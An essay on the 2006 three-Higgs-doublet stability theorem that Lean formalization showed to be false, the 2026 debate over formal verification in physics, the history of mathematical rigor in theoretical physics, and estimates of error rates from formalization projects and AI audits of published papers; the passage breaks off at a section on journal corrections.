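Similar problems have arisen in models with three doublets. Physicists often check stability only along neutral directions, which conserve electric charge. *Machine Learning insights on the Z3 3HDM with Dark Matter* (2026) recounts earlier work on one such model, which showed that a potential can pass this test and still fall without limit along directions that break charge conservation. Ivanov and Francisco Vazão discuss the subject in their 2020 paper "Yet another lesson on the stability conditions in multi-Higgs potentials".

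Published corrections are common too. Maniatis and Nachtmann (2015) needed 29 pages for their *Erratum to: Stability and symmetry breaking in the general three-Higgs-doublet model*. Yisheng Song and Liqun Qi had to issue an erratum (2025) to a paper on stability conditions that they had published only the year before. In the reference list of *Fate of Metastable Vacua in the Type-II Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, seven consecutive entries are papers from 2004 to 2008 on potentials with several Higgs doublets, the 2006 paper among them. Three of the seven carry errata, all dated within about a year of the original. (Some of these may fix no more than a misprint.)

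This record is weak evidence that the specialty would eventually have corrected the 2006 theorem, since the list of errata includes only the errors that somebody found, and twenty years had passed without a correction. A physicist who samples thousands of random potentials and minimizes each one numerically has a fair chance of noticing a wrong condition on the quartic part, because some of the approved potentials will have no lower bound. The 2006 error concerns marginal potentials, which random sampling does not produce, so the same exercise would never reveal it. This helps explain how the error could last.

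The remaining way to find the error was to read the argument and doubt it. That would not have required advanced mathematics, and the counterexample in its rotated form is simple enough to find by hand. But few people needed the marginal case, so few had a reason to check it. Without formalization, the error would probably have stayed in the literature much longer. Tooby-Smith had no special interest in the marginal case either, but to prove the theorem in Lean he had to cover it too.

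## What did people argue in March and April 2026?

Nobody seems to have disputed the counterexample. People argued about what physicists should conclude from it, but few did so in writing. Tooby-Smith made most of the case himself in the preprint. *New Scientist* covered the finding, and blogs and small outlets used language models to write some of the other commentary.

### Two claims in the preprint

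Tooby-Smith draws what he calls a "worrying extrapolation" that many other physics papers probably contain similar errors, since one of the first papers that anyone tried to formalize had failed. His argument is more convincing because he expected this paper to be right. An error in a paper chosen because it looked doubtful would be little evidence about the rest of the literature. Still, one paper is a very small sample, and "one of the first" leaves open how many others people had formalized without finding errors.

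He also wants formal verification to become the "gold standard" for physics papers. He does not blame the 2006 authors, who in his words used "the best methods and techniques available at the time". But Mathlib and Physlib have since made formalization easier, so he thinks physicists can now ask for more. He expects formal verification to expose errors and also to give physicists confidence in papers that are correct.

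A journal that required formal proofs would still leave some decisions to an author's judgment. Tooby-Smith, for example, sensibly decided not to formalize Theorem 1. The journal would need a rule for when an author may stop formalizing.

### What the coverage blurred

A person, not AI, found the error, translating the paper into Lean and coming up with the counterexample. Lean, which is not an AI system, only checked the result. *The Audit Era of Science Begins* describes twenty years in which physicists accepted the paper and then adds, "Then a computer checked it," which sounds as if someone fed the paper into a machine and got back a verdict. *How AI is dismantling the peer review consensus in physics*, a magazine article in circulation by late March 2026, treats finding flaws in physics derivations as a job for AI systems. It may turn out to be one, but the Bath case is not evidence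 for that.

Machine Herald reported that the paper's central theorem was "demonstrably false" and that the formal check left "no room for ambiguity". The theorem is false, but the computer checked only the failure of condition C. Readers of the report could think the whole paper was invalid, though it appeared three weeks before Tooby-Smith's revision limited the problem to the marginal case. The report also called the error the first of its kind but omitted Tooby-Smith's qualifier, "to the best of our knowledge".

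Machine Herald's item, which a language model wrote, also contains a plainer mistake. It correctly reports that the original authors had acknowledged the error and would publish an erratum, but it cites the preprint for this, and neither version of the preprint mentions it.

Both pieces call the paper widely cited, as Tooby-Smith does. *The Audit Era of Science Begins* goes further and credits it with "shaping work in particle theory". That is fair for the specialty that studies models with several Higgs doublets, but overstated for particle physics as a whole. The second doublet is hypothetical, and no measurement of the Higgs boson discovered in 2012 depends on the theorem.

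The same post claims that physics has no equivalent of Mathlib. Physlib's contributors were already trying to build one, though it was far smaller than Mathlib. In March, Machine Herald counted seven maintainers and more than 2,500 recorded changes to the code. By November, Tooby-Smith reported 120 contributors and about five proposed additions a day.

### All of physics, or only the mathematics?

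A more modest position than Tooby-Smith's is that formal proof should cover only the mathematical parts of physics. *The Audit Era of Science Begins* comes close to this. Its author expects a "hybrid model" in which physicists propose and interpret theories while software checks the logic. The post names Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, among those who have argued that the methods used in mathematics can extend to theoretical physics. The main obstacle it identifies is the size of the job, since people would have to translate decades of theory, largely by hand at first, before machines could take over much of the work.

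The two positions are closer than they sound. Lean cannot determine whether nature has a second Higgs doublet or whether the classical potential is a good enough approximation, so even a gold standard would apply only to the mathematics. Tooby-Smith seems to accept this, since he stresses in his November slides that human reviewers check everything that goes into Physlib, partly to make sure the physics is right.

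That leaves two real disagreements, over whether formal proof should be compulsory and over where the mathematics in a paper ends. *How AI is dismantling the peer review consensus in physics* leaves little room for such a boundary, stating that "Physics claims, at the formal level, are mathematical claims." This is true of the step from a given potential to its stability condition, but not of the choice of potential, which a referee has to judge on physical grounds. Physicists can still disagree about whether a correct formal proof captures the theory they care about. For example, in March Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *Formalization of QFT?* (2026) to a claim to have formalized quantum field theory.

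### Does a harmless error count?

No physicist appears to have argued at length in public that spring that the error was minor and affected no later results, perhaps because Tooby-Smith had conceded most of this in the first version of the preprint. *The Audit Era of Science Begins* also describes the damage as contained. Machine Herald was more cautious and pointed out that nobody had systematically checked which later results relied on the false claim.

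The reply is stronger than its lack of defenders suggests. Anyone who extrapolates from the Bath case should also extrapolate from the fact that the error did almost no harm. Formalizing old papers may well turn up mostly errors that matter little, because physicists tend to find the errors in the results they rely on most by using them.

New papers are different because nobody has used their results yet. An erratum supplied Kannike's missing condition, which probably mattered more for physics, only after two years. A formal proof before publication could have caught the omission. Harmless errors can also spread. In 2015 the claim about condition C spread to models with more doublets, where someone might one day need the marginal case. The Bath finding is therefore decent evidence that referees miss mathematical errors, but poor evidence that those errors do physics much harm.

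### AI referees under editors' rules

*The Audit Era of Science Begins*, which its author drafted with help from ChatGPT, ends by proposing that AI systems help review manuscripts under instructions that editors write. The AI would have to check the reasoning step by step, identify the assumptions, validate statistical claims, and separate facts from inference and speculation. Editors would keep authority over the outcome. The post argues that AI is already capable enough for this, and that the danger is that without common rules its reviews would be overconfident or inconsistent.

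The Bath case does little to support this proposal. Physicists can trust the counterexample because anyone can run the Lean proof again or work through the algebra by hand. A language model's review is more like another referee's report. Strict instructions may improve it, but somebody still has to check whether its objections are right. An AI told to list every assumption might well have identified that the 2006 argument needed a single lower bound for all directions, but the Bath work did not test this because a person did the reviewing.

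An AI system could instead write a formal proof for Lean to check, which would remove the need to trust the AI's reasoning. But in November, a post on Xena, a blog that Buzzard started, warned that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it.

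## Why has theoretical physics not worked to mathematical standards of rigor?

Tooby-Smith would like physicists to supply machine-checked proofs, but most physics papers do not contain ordinary proofs either. Douglas, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, writes in *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026) that, unlike in mathematics, most results in theoretical physics are not theorems but rest on arguments that the community trusts without a rigorous proof. Physicists trust such an argument because its parts are consistent with each other, other methods give the same answer, and the answer accounts for experiments. Douglas thinks a result of this kind can be as certain as anything in science.

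His example is the Seiberg–Witten solution, an exact description of how a simplified relative of the theory of nuclear forces behaves at low energy. Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten identified the solution using arguments from symmetry and consistency, and Nikita Nekrasov later confirmed it by a different calculation. When Douglas wrote in July 2026, physicists treated it as settled, although nobody had derived it rigorously from first principles.

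### Tools without a full definition

A proof needs definitions, and some of the main tools of particle physics lack complete ones. The best-known case is the path integral. To find how likely a particle is to get from one place to another, a physicist adds up a contribution from every path the particle could take. Each contribution is a complex number of size 1, e^(iS/ħ), where S is a number computed from the path and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. In quantum field theory, the sum runs over every possible configuration of the fields throughout space and time.

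This sum is hard to define. There are infinitely many configurations, so it has to be an integral, and an ordinary integral weights each region by its volume. But a space of field configurations has infinitely many dimensions, and ordinary volume has no usable equivalent there. A ball of radius 1 in such a space contains infinitely many separate balls of radius ¼, one centered halfway out along each axis. If volume does not depend on position, the small balls all have the same volume, so either they have zero volume or the large ball has infinite volume. The contributions also don't shrink as the configurations become more irregular, so nothing obvious makes the total converge.

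Physicists work around this in two ways. They replace continuous space and time with a finite grid, which turns the path integral into an ordinary integral over many variables, or they expand the answer in powers of the interaction strength. Neither method proves that the theory being approximated is well defined. Mathematicians have proved this for some simpler theories, but many remain wary of path integrals in general. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), report a rule of thumb among mathematicians that anything using these integrals must be speculative, which is unfair to the work that has been proved.

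Another standard tool, the interaction picture, relies on an assumption that fails for relativistic theories under standard conditions. A physicist splits the energy of a system into a part for free particles, which is easy to solve, and a part for their interaction. The calculation then treats the particles as free ones whose state the interaction gradually changes. This assumes that the free and interacting fields share the same space of quantum states and are linked by a transformation that preserves probabilities. Haag's 1955 theorem rules this out by showing that if such a link exists at even one moment, the supposedly interacting fields are also free.

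Taken literally, the interaction picture works only for particles that do not interact. Textbooks teach it anyway and use it to derive Feynman diagrams, the basis of most predictions for particle colliders. The usual defense is that physicists calculate in a finite volume with a shortest allowed distance, where the assumptions of Haag's theorem fail, and remove these limits only at the end.

Waiting for rigorous proofs would have delayed physics by decades. In 1954, Yang and Mills wrote down the type of theory that covers electromagnetism and both nuclear forces. No one proved that such a theory exists until OpenAI did in the fall of 2026. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that they checked the proof.

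### Approximations that work

Even when each step of a calculation is well defined, physicists often cannot prove that the result is close to the right answer. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, gives its predictions as a series in powers of a small number, about 1/137. The first few terms give a value for the electron's magnetic strength that agrees with measurement to about one part in a trillion, but most physicists believe the full series has no finite sum.

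Freeman Dyson explained in 1952 why the perturbation series in quantum electrodynamics should diverge. If the series converged for a small positive interaction strength, it would also converge for a small negative one. But with a negative strength, charges of the same sign would attract each other, and empty space could keep lowering its energy by producing more and more particles, so the theory should not give sensible finite answers.

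A much simpler series shows how a sum that diverges can still be useful:

1 − g + 2g² − 6g³ + 24g⁴ − …

Expanding the integral of e^(−t)/(1 + gt), taken over t from zero to infinity, in powers of g gives a series in which the coefficient of gⁿ is n!, with alternating signs. At g = 0.1, the integral equals 0.91563. Stopping the series at g⁴ gives 0.9164, and stopping at g⁹ gives 0.91546, which is closer. After that, the terms start to grow, and stopping at g²⁵ gives about −0.2.

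For this series, a mathematician can prove that the error is always smaller than the first term left out, so it is clear when to stop. Physicists have no such guarantee for quantum electrodynamics. nLab's *quantization of Yang-Mills theory* lists work that rigorously constructs this kind of series for the theories of the Standard Model, but that does not establish how close the first few terms come to the true value. Physicists trust those terms because they keep agreeing with experiments.

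Physicists sometimes use a mathematical idea before anyone has defined it rigorously. Paul Dirac calculated with a "function" that is zero everywhere except at one point and still has an area of 1 under it. No ordinary function has both properties. Physicists used it for well over a decade before Laurent Schwartz gave it a proper definition in the 1940s, and their results held up.

### What physicists check instead

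Physicists have other ways to catch mistakes. One is to check a limiting case. For example, Einstein's formula for kinetic energy has to reduce to Newton's ½mv² at low speed. Another is to use symmetry. Particle physicists often carry an arbitrary number, the gauge parameter, through a long calculation, although nothing measurable can depend on it. If it is still in the final result, they know they made a mistake.

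Some physicists have thought such checks sufficient. Jaffe and Quinn recall that Richard Feynman was happy to test a mathematical statement on a few well-chosen cases. They also quote Philip Anderson, who wrote that mathematical rigor is "irrelevant and impossible" in theoretical physics. Anderson believed he was repeating Lev Landau, but the original, in a textbook by Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz, only calls rigor "illusory".

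The muon's magnetism shows what these checks can do when physicists combine experiment with independent calculation. A muon is a particle like the electron but heavier, and it acts as a tiny magnet. The magnet's strength depends slightly on every kind of particle that can briefly appear and vanish nearby, including undiscovered ones. A mismatch between the measured and predicted strengths would be a sign of new physics, perhaps a fifth force. For about twenty years, there seemed to be such a mismatch.

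In April 2026, Zoltan Fodor of Penn State and colleagues published a new calculation in *Nature* that eliminated the mismatch. "The old interactions can explain the value completely," Fodor said in Ars Technica's *Physicists think they've solved the muon mystery* (2026). The hard part of the prediction is the effect of the strong nuclear force. Earlier predictions had mostly taken this effect from measurements of collisions between electrons and their antiparticles, but Fodor's group obtained most of it by simulating the force on a grid.

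Formal verification would probably not have helped, because the difficulty lay in the input data and the numerical methods, and a prediction can follow perfectly from data that are slightly off. A different kind of calculation did help. Repeating a calculation with the same inputs is a weak check, however many people do it. According to Fodor, the earlier calculations had all pointed toward a discrepancy as they became more precise, so their agreement was misleading.

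The check was also slow, even though the number was one of the most closely watched in particle physics. Results that nobody expects to overturn the Standard Model get far less attention.

### Speed and the division of labor

Theoretical physicists also leave some of the checking to experimenters. Jaffe and Quinn trace this to around 1900, when European physics split into theorists and experimenters. The split came more slowly in the United States. Historians generally credit E. C. Kemble at Harvard with the first American doctorate in purely theoretical physics, in 1917, and even his thesis had an experimental appendix. After the split, a theorist could publish an idea without verifying it, because experimenters would test it. Mathematicians have no experimenters to rely on, so whoever proposes a theorem normally has to prove it.

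Proofs take time, and physicists often lose interest before mathematicians finish. Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), observed that "What mathematicians can rigorously prove is rarely a hot topic in physics." In the same collection, Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician known for fractals, gave the example of percolation, the problem of whether water can cross a large grid of pipes when each pipe is open or blocked at random. The mathematician John Hammersley invented the problem, but physicists took it over and established a long list of properties while mathematicians fell far behind. Mandelbrot predicted that physicists would notice the eventual proofs only if these went beyond what physicists already knew or were shorter or clearer than their own arguments.

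Physicists also expect their literature to go out of date. The mathematician Isadore Singer, whom Jaffe and Quinn cite, compared it to a blackboard that someone has to erase from time to time. An error in a paper that nobody will read in ten years does little damage. But physicists went on citing the 2006 paper for twenty years.

Career concerns have also discouraged rigorous work. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a blog post by a former theoretical physicist, explains that few people worked on making Yang–Mills theory rigorous because most physicists knew too little mathematics, most mathematicians knew too little physics, and the problem looked too hard to build a career on. The post adds that this reasoning is out of date now that AI can produce proofs quickly.

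### The argument that Jaffe and Quinn started

In the 1980s, some theorists began working on ideas that no experiment could test. String theory concerns energies far beyond the reach of any accelerator, but it led to many new ideas in pure mathematics. Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, and Quinn, a topologist at Virginia Tech, argued that mathematicians had become the experimenters for these physicists, testing their claims by trying to prove them. Jaffe and Quinn welcomed this but worried that mathematicians would start to copy the physicists' habits.

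Their main concern was reliability. Mathematicians can build on published theorems without rechecking them because, in Jaffe and Quinn's view, papers in the core journals are nearly always sound. Even a small number of serious errors would force everyone to spend much more time checking. They also worried that when someone announces a theorem with only a sketch of a proof, whoever fills in the details gets little credit, so the work may never get done and the area can stall.

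In 1973, two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a proof that phase transitions occur in relativistic quantum field theory, a question Jaffe and two colleagues were also working on. Two years later the proof had still not appeared, so Jaffe and his colleagues resumed their own work and eventually found two proofs. A couple of years after that, Dobrushin and Minlos published a retraction.

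Jaffe and Quinn proposed rules they summed up as "truth in advertising". Authors should either give a complete proof or admit their work is incomplete. In speculative papers, "conjecture" should replace "theorem", "predict" should replace "show", and ideally the title should carry a warning. A major share of the credit should go to whoever supplies the proof. Journals should stop publishing announcements of results unless they have already accepted the full version.

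In his reply to Jaffe and Quinn, Atiyah, one of the century's leading geometers, agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments but found the article authoritarian. He thought its attitude would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age", because new ideas are usually dubious at first. He also pointed out that mathematicians still credited William Hodge with a central theorem in geometry, even though his proof was faulty and others had to repair it. The algebraist Saunders Mac Lane made the opposite objection, that Jaffe and Quinn were too fond of physics, and wrote that "it is not mathematics until it is finally proved."

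Albert Schwarz, a mathematical physicist, thought the proposed vocabulary was too crude. In 1987 he had conjectured that the Jones polynomial, a formula that helps tell knots apart, comes from a quantum field theory. A year later, Witten gave a detailed heuristic argument for this conjecture and went much further. Under the proposed rules, both would count as conjectures. Schwarz suggested a range of labels, from a complete proof to a heuristic argument that nobody could make rigorous by the same methods.

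William Thurston, a geometer whose work Jaffe and Quinn had criticized, replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians aim at human understanding and that proofs are only part of how they reach it. He thought mathematics was reliable mainly because people think critically about each other's ideas, and much less because they check the formal steps. He called it "preposterous" to claim that mathematics as practiced is anywhere near formally correct. He wrote that getting a computer program to run at all demands a standard of correctness a couple of orders of magnitude higher than a valid proof does.

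Thurston also foresaw something like Lean. He expected that within "not too many years" interactive programs would help people compile large pieces of formally correct mathematics and become part of a mathematician's ordinary working environment. At the time, he considered formal proofs out of reach and mostly irrelevant.

Thurston cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as one that experts quickly came to believe because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994) that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993. They were right to wait, because the proof had a serious gap. But Wiles closed it in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor, so the experts had also been right that the approach would work.

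Thurston's own case is also mixed. Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had never fully published his proof of part of the geometrization conjecture, which concerns the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces, and that this had become a roadblock for many researchers. Thurston replied that he had sent detailed notes to about 1,200 people. Grigori Perelman's proof of the whole conjecture in 2002 and 2003 removed the roadblock, but only after two decades.

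Jaffe and Quinn have the stronger argument on honest labeling, which even Atiyah broadly accepted. They are less convincing on credit, since mathematicians seem to have managed without a fixed rule. Thurston's account of how a community keeps itself reliable is plausible for experts who talk to one another, but people outside that group mostly have only the published paper. The exchange gives little support for imposing mathematical standards on physics as a whole. In their response, Jaffe and Quinn stressed that they had not been addressing "physicists doing physics", for whom a looser style might be entirely appropriate.

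### A count of curves that the physicists got right

Two years before the article appeared, physicists working in the looser style had won a famous contest over the quintic threefold, the set of solutions of a degree-five polynomial equation in four-dimensional projective space. Geometers had long wanted to know how many curves of each degree it contains. A curve of degree one is a line, and a curve of degree two is a conic, such as a circle or an ellipse.

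In 1991, Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes predicted the numbers for all degrees at once. They relied on mirror symmetry, an idea from string theory that pairs the quintic with a very different space, its mirror, in such a way that both give the same physics. A count that is very hard on the quintic then becomes a manageable calculation on the mirror. Nobody had proved that this was legitimate. The calculation produces a series:

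5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + …

If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of curves of degree one, two and three, the theory requires the coefficients after the 5 to equal n₁, n₁ + 8n₂ and n₁ + 27n₃. Solving for each in turn gives

n₁ = 2,875

n₂ = (4,876,875 − 2,875)/8 = 609,250

n₃ = (8,564,575,000 − 2,875)/27 = 317,206,375

Mathematicians already knew the first two numbers. Morrison's *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds* (1992) explains that the number of lines was a classical result and that Sheldon Katz had counted the conics. The divisions also give whole numbers, which would be unlikely to continue for many terms if the series were wrong.

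Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had computed the third number by methods that geometers trusted and got 2,682,549,425, more than eight times the physicists' figure. Many mathematicians assumed that the physicists were wrong. Then Ellingsrud and Strømme found a bug in their computer program, and after fixing it they also got 317,206,375. The prediction ended up "capturing the imagination of the mathematical community", according to *Mirror symmetry* (2015). Later in the 1990s, Alexander Givental and, separately, Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau proved the formula for every degree.

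This episode shows the strength of physical reasoning, but it is limited evidence against rigor. The wrong number came from a faulty program that nobody had proved correct, not from a proof. The physicists also needed the mathematicians, because nobody could have been sure of the third number without a second calculation. Schwarz reported that even after many more such matches, neither side was satisfied, because both wanted to know why the numbers agreed.

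### What excuse did the 2006 theorem have?

Most of these reasons do not apply to the 2006 theorem. It does not involve a path integral or the interaction picture. The potential is a polynomial in eight real variables, and mathematicians have had exact definitions of everything in the theorem since the nineteenth century. Treating the Higgs fields classically is an approximation, but that step comes before the theorem, which is an exact claim about a polynomial and is either true or false.

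The usual checks could do little to expose the error. Feynman's method of trying a few well-chosen cases would probably have supported the theorem, because it fails only in the marginal case. No experiment could contradict it, and hardly anyone had a reason to attempt an independent calculation.

The division of labor explains the missing proofs better than lack of time does, because the proofs were short. The result was too mathematical for an experimenter to test and too specialized to attract mathematicians, so only the authors and their referees were responsible for checking it, and they followed the normal habits of their field.

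The labels that Jaffe and Quinn proposed would not have helped either. Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics, pointed out in his reply that the difficult problem is "the honest mistake", a result that both the author and the referee sincerely believe to be proved. The 2006 paper called its result a theorem because its authors thought it was one. Jaffe and Quinn write that casual reasoning in the eighteenth century caused a plague of problems in analysis, some of them over uniform convergence. Mathematicians adopted stricter proofs to deal with such problems. The 2006 argument went wrong in much the same way, by taking a pointwise bound for a uniform one.

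## How many physics papers contain errors like this one?

Nobody knows, and nobody appears to have formalized a random sample of physics papers to find out. Tooby-Smith's "worrying extrapolation" rests on one false theorem. The rest of the evidence comes from a few other formalizations, AI audits of published papers, and journal corrections. The error rates from these sources range from below 1% to almost 100% because they count very different things as errors.

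### One paper out of how many?

Suppose the 2006 paper was one of five that people had tried to formalize, and the other four were sound. The observed error rate would be 20%, but five papers are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If a fraction p of comparable papers had such an error, the chance of finding at least one in five would be 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which is below 2.5% when p is below 0.5%. The chance of finding no more than one would be (1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴, which is below 2.5% when p is above 72%. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.5% to 72%.

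Tooby-Smith does not give the real number of attempts, and the interval depends heavily on it:

| Papers tried, one with an error | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.3% to 99% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.05% to 11% |

The calculation also assumes that the papers were a random sample, which they were not. Tooby-Smith expected the paper to be correct because of its mathematical style, but that style also exposed it to this kind of failure, because the paper stated an exact theorem about every potential in the model. Many physics papers report a measurement, a simulation or an approximate calculation and contain no such theorem to refute. The extrapolation therefore applies at most to papers that claim exact mathematical results, and it isn't obvious that those are less likely than average to contain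 errors.

Reporting bias could also make errors seem more common than they are. If 1% of papers had a false main theorem and a hundred people each formalized one paper, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them found an error. That person would write a paper about it, while the others would add routine code to a library and few physicists would hear of it. But there were probably far fewer than a hundred attempts in early 2026. With five attempts and a true rate of 1%, the chance of finding any error is about 5%. So if the number was that small, the Bath finding is mild evidence that the rate is above 1%.

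Not much has changed since. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, October 2026) says that formalization "has already begun to find some errors", and again gives the 2006 paper as its example. It would presumably have listed other false theorems if formalization had been finding them regularly.

### From typos to false foundations

Any error rate depends on what counts as an error. The mildest is a typo, such as a minus sign missing in print but present in the author's calculation. A repairable gap is a step that does not follow, although the conclusion is true and a better argument for it can be found. A false statement can also do no harm because everyone who used it happened to use it where it holds, as with the 2006 theorem. The worst is a false result that other work relies on.

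Physics has had at least one famous example of the worst case. In 1932, John von Neumann published a proof that no theory with hidden variables could underlie quantum mechanics, and for about thirty years many physicists considered the matter closed. The proof assumed that the average of a sum of two quantities always equals the sum of their averages, even in a hidden state and even when the two can't be measured together. Grete Hermann objected to this assumption in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed the problem until John Bell made the same objection in 1966. The mathematics was sound, so Lean would have accepted the proof. Stating the assumption as a separate hypothesis might have made the objection easier to see, but a physicist would still have had to make it.

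It is hard to tell how much an error matters from the error alone. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a test of how well language models find problems in mathematics papers, reports that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, because either may involve only a couple of symbols. People do this too. In September 2026, a mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) described a reader, possibly using AI, who had sent in a counterexample to a lemma in one of the mathematician's papers. The lemma was false, but the theorem did not need it. Both the reader and the referee had missed a wrong description of a key definition earlier in the paper, on which all the later results depended.

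### What formalization has found elsewhere in physics

The best-documented case besides Bath is the generalized quantum Stein's lemma. An experimenter receives n quantum systems and has to decide whether they are n copies of a certain state ρ or in one of a set of less useful states, such as those without entanglement. If the experimenter accepts a small fixed risk of wrongly rejecting ρ, the risk of wrongly accepting it shrinks exponentially as n grows. The lemma gives the rate at which it shrinks.

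Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio published a proof in 2010 that other results came to depend on, including a claim that entanglement can in principle be converted from one form to another and back without loss. In 2023, a group that included both of them reported a gap in the proof, which they had found without a proof assistant. The gap had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. It left the dependent results without support and raised the possibility that the original result was false. After considerable effort, Masahito Hayashi and Hayata Yamasaki, and separately Ludovico Lami, found new proofs. According to *Lean-Quantum* (2026), one of these needs weaker assumptions than the original.

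Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati then translated the Hayashi–Yamasaki proof into Lean (*A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, 2025) and found that two steps mishandled infinity. The lemma involves relative entropy, a measure of how easily two states can be told apart, which can be infinite. Infinite terms cannot be canceled, because a + ∞ = b + ∞ is true whatever a and b are. One step subtracted two relative entropies and canceled terms as if everything were finite, so Meiburg and colleagues rewrote it using only sums. The other step began with an arbitrary sequence of states and repeatedly reduced the difference between two quantities by a fixed proportion. An infinite difference would stay infinite, so the proof has to begin with a sequence for which the difference is finite, which was easy to find.

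Meiburg and colleagues call these "minor imprecisions", which seems fair. They might have missed the first, a faulty subtraction, if they had defined relative entropy differently. Mathlib often assigns zero where an expression has no finite value, and following that convention would have made the work easier. They kept the infinite values, and they write that they could not otherwise have caught the error.

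Tooby-Smith asks how many papers "would not pass this higher level of scrutiny". The Hayashi–Yamasaki paper also fails that standard if it is taken literally, because Lean rejects the subtraction as written. Both research papers therefore failed the strict test, but only one had a false theorem. A failure rate for physics papers is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it counts all papers that fail the strict test or only those with false theorems.

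Formalization in chemical physics has mostly exposed unstated conditions. In a 2024 paper in *Digital Discovery*, Maxwell Bobbin and colleagues formalized two standard theories of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a surface. To complete the proofs in Lean, they had to add mathematical conditions that the original authors had not reported. The Brunauer–Emmett–Teller theory shows how such a condition can hide. It lets molecules pile up in any number of layers, so its derivation uses the infinite sum

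1 + x + x² + x³ + … = 1/(1 − x)

where x is the pressure divided by the pressure at which the gas condenses. The formula holds only when x is less than 1. At x = 2, it gives −1 for a sum of positive numbers. No chemist would be misled, because at that pressure the gas would already have turned to liquid.

One project does give a rate per result. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that uses AI to formalize a paper while the author decides what the paper should claim. Five of the seven results in one paper and 15 of the 29 in another needed revision. The tool proposed a repair in every case, and the main results remained largely as stated. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the findings are consistent with the Stein's lemma case, in which formalization found small problems and the theorem remained true.

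Tooby-Smith's claim to have found the first non-trivial error also seems to hold up, largely because he worded it carefully. He mentions the imprecisions in the Stein's lemma proof himself and counts them as minor. The much larger gap in the 2010 proof does not qualify because people found it without formalizing anything. The closest rival is a flawed proof that *Ax-Prover* (2025) reported five months before the Bath preprint. It assumed that a certain minimum existed, which fails if no vector meets the required conditions. But the theorem is still true, and it is about matrices over finite fields, which is mathematics rather than physics. An older case could still surface, since people have been formalizing parts of physics for more than a decade and there seems to be no register of the errors they found.

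### What AI audits have found

Language models can read thousands of papers, so their audits avoid the problem of tiny samples, though they have others. In August 2026, Nature's *AI agents sniff out decades-old errors in scientific literature* summarized several such efforts, which found errors ranging from typos to wrong boiling points. It gave no overall error rate.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, estimate how common errors are in machine learning papers. They ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid derivations and miscalculated tables, and flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. It flagged none in only 19 papers. Depending on the venue, between 24% and 36% of papers had at least one flagged mistake that might be substantive. Bianchi and colleagues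 checked 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 83%. The checker found only 60% of the mistakes they had planted in other papers, so it probably missed many real ones.

The figure of a quarter to a third of papers supports Tooby-Smith's fear less than it seems to, because "substantive" covered anything that could change a result, affect its interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. One example is a paper that described a dataset as a hundred times larger than it was, an error worth correcting but much less serious than a false theorem.

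The rates for mathematics are lower. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used an AI system to look for mathematical errors in papers on the preprint server arXiv. The system reported errors in 6.1% of 3,720 papers on category theory and in 11.4% of papers on dynamical systems. Across all fields, the rates ranged from 3.6% to 13.6%. (Rivin gives the sample size as over 37,000 papers in one place and over 65,000 in another.) Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes a smaller but better-confirmed check. AI flagged five of a few dozen papers, and Castillo-Ramirez verified that all five contained a mistake. The sample was not random either. One of the five was Castillo-Ramirez's own paper, which contained a calculation the author had long doubted.

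In November 2026, a widely shared post by Casey Handmer announced that an audit by Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined the claim. The audit had screened about 50,000 papers, but only for things like plagiarism and retractions. The 872 errors came from 659 papers checked in more detail, 200 of them chosen because they were the most cited. Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, to look at some of the findings. The first alleged that a 2015 paper's simulated galaxies matched observations only because its authors had mixed different calibrations. Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and did not consider it an error. He had no motive to defend the paper, having co-written one that criticized the same claim. Torrey examined only a few cases, so the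 true share of false alarms is unknown, but 872 is not a reliable count of errors in astrophysics.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) had three models look for "clear errors" in articles from eight journals. One model reported them in almost every article, and the results depended much more on the model than on the journal. A manual check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases, both too complicated to settle. Garbled text can also inflate error counts. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. The revised version retracts this interpretation and explains that a space lost when software extracts text from a PDF can make a genuine reference look invented. A lost minus sign could similarly make a correct equation look wrong.

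### What journals correct

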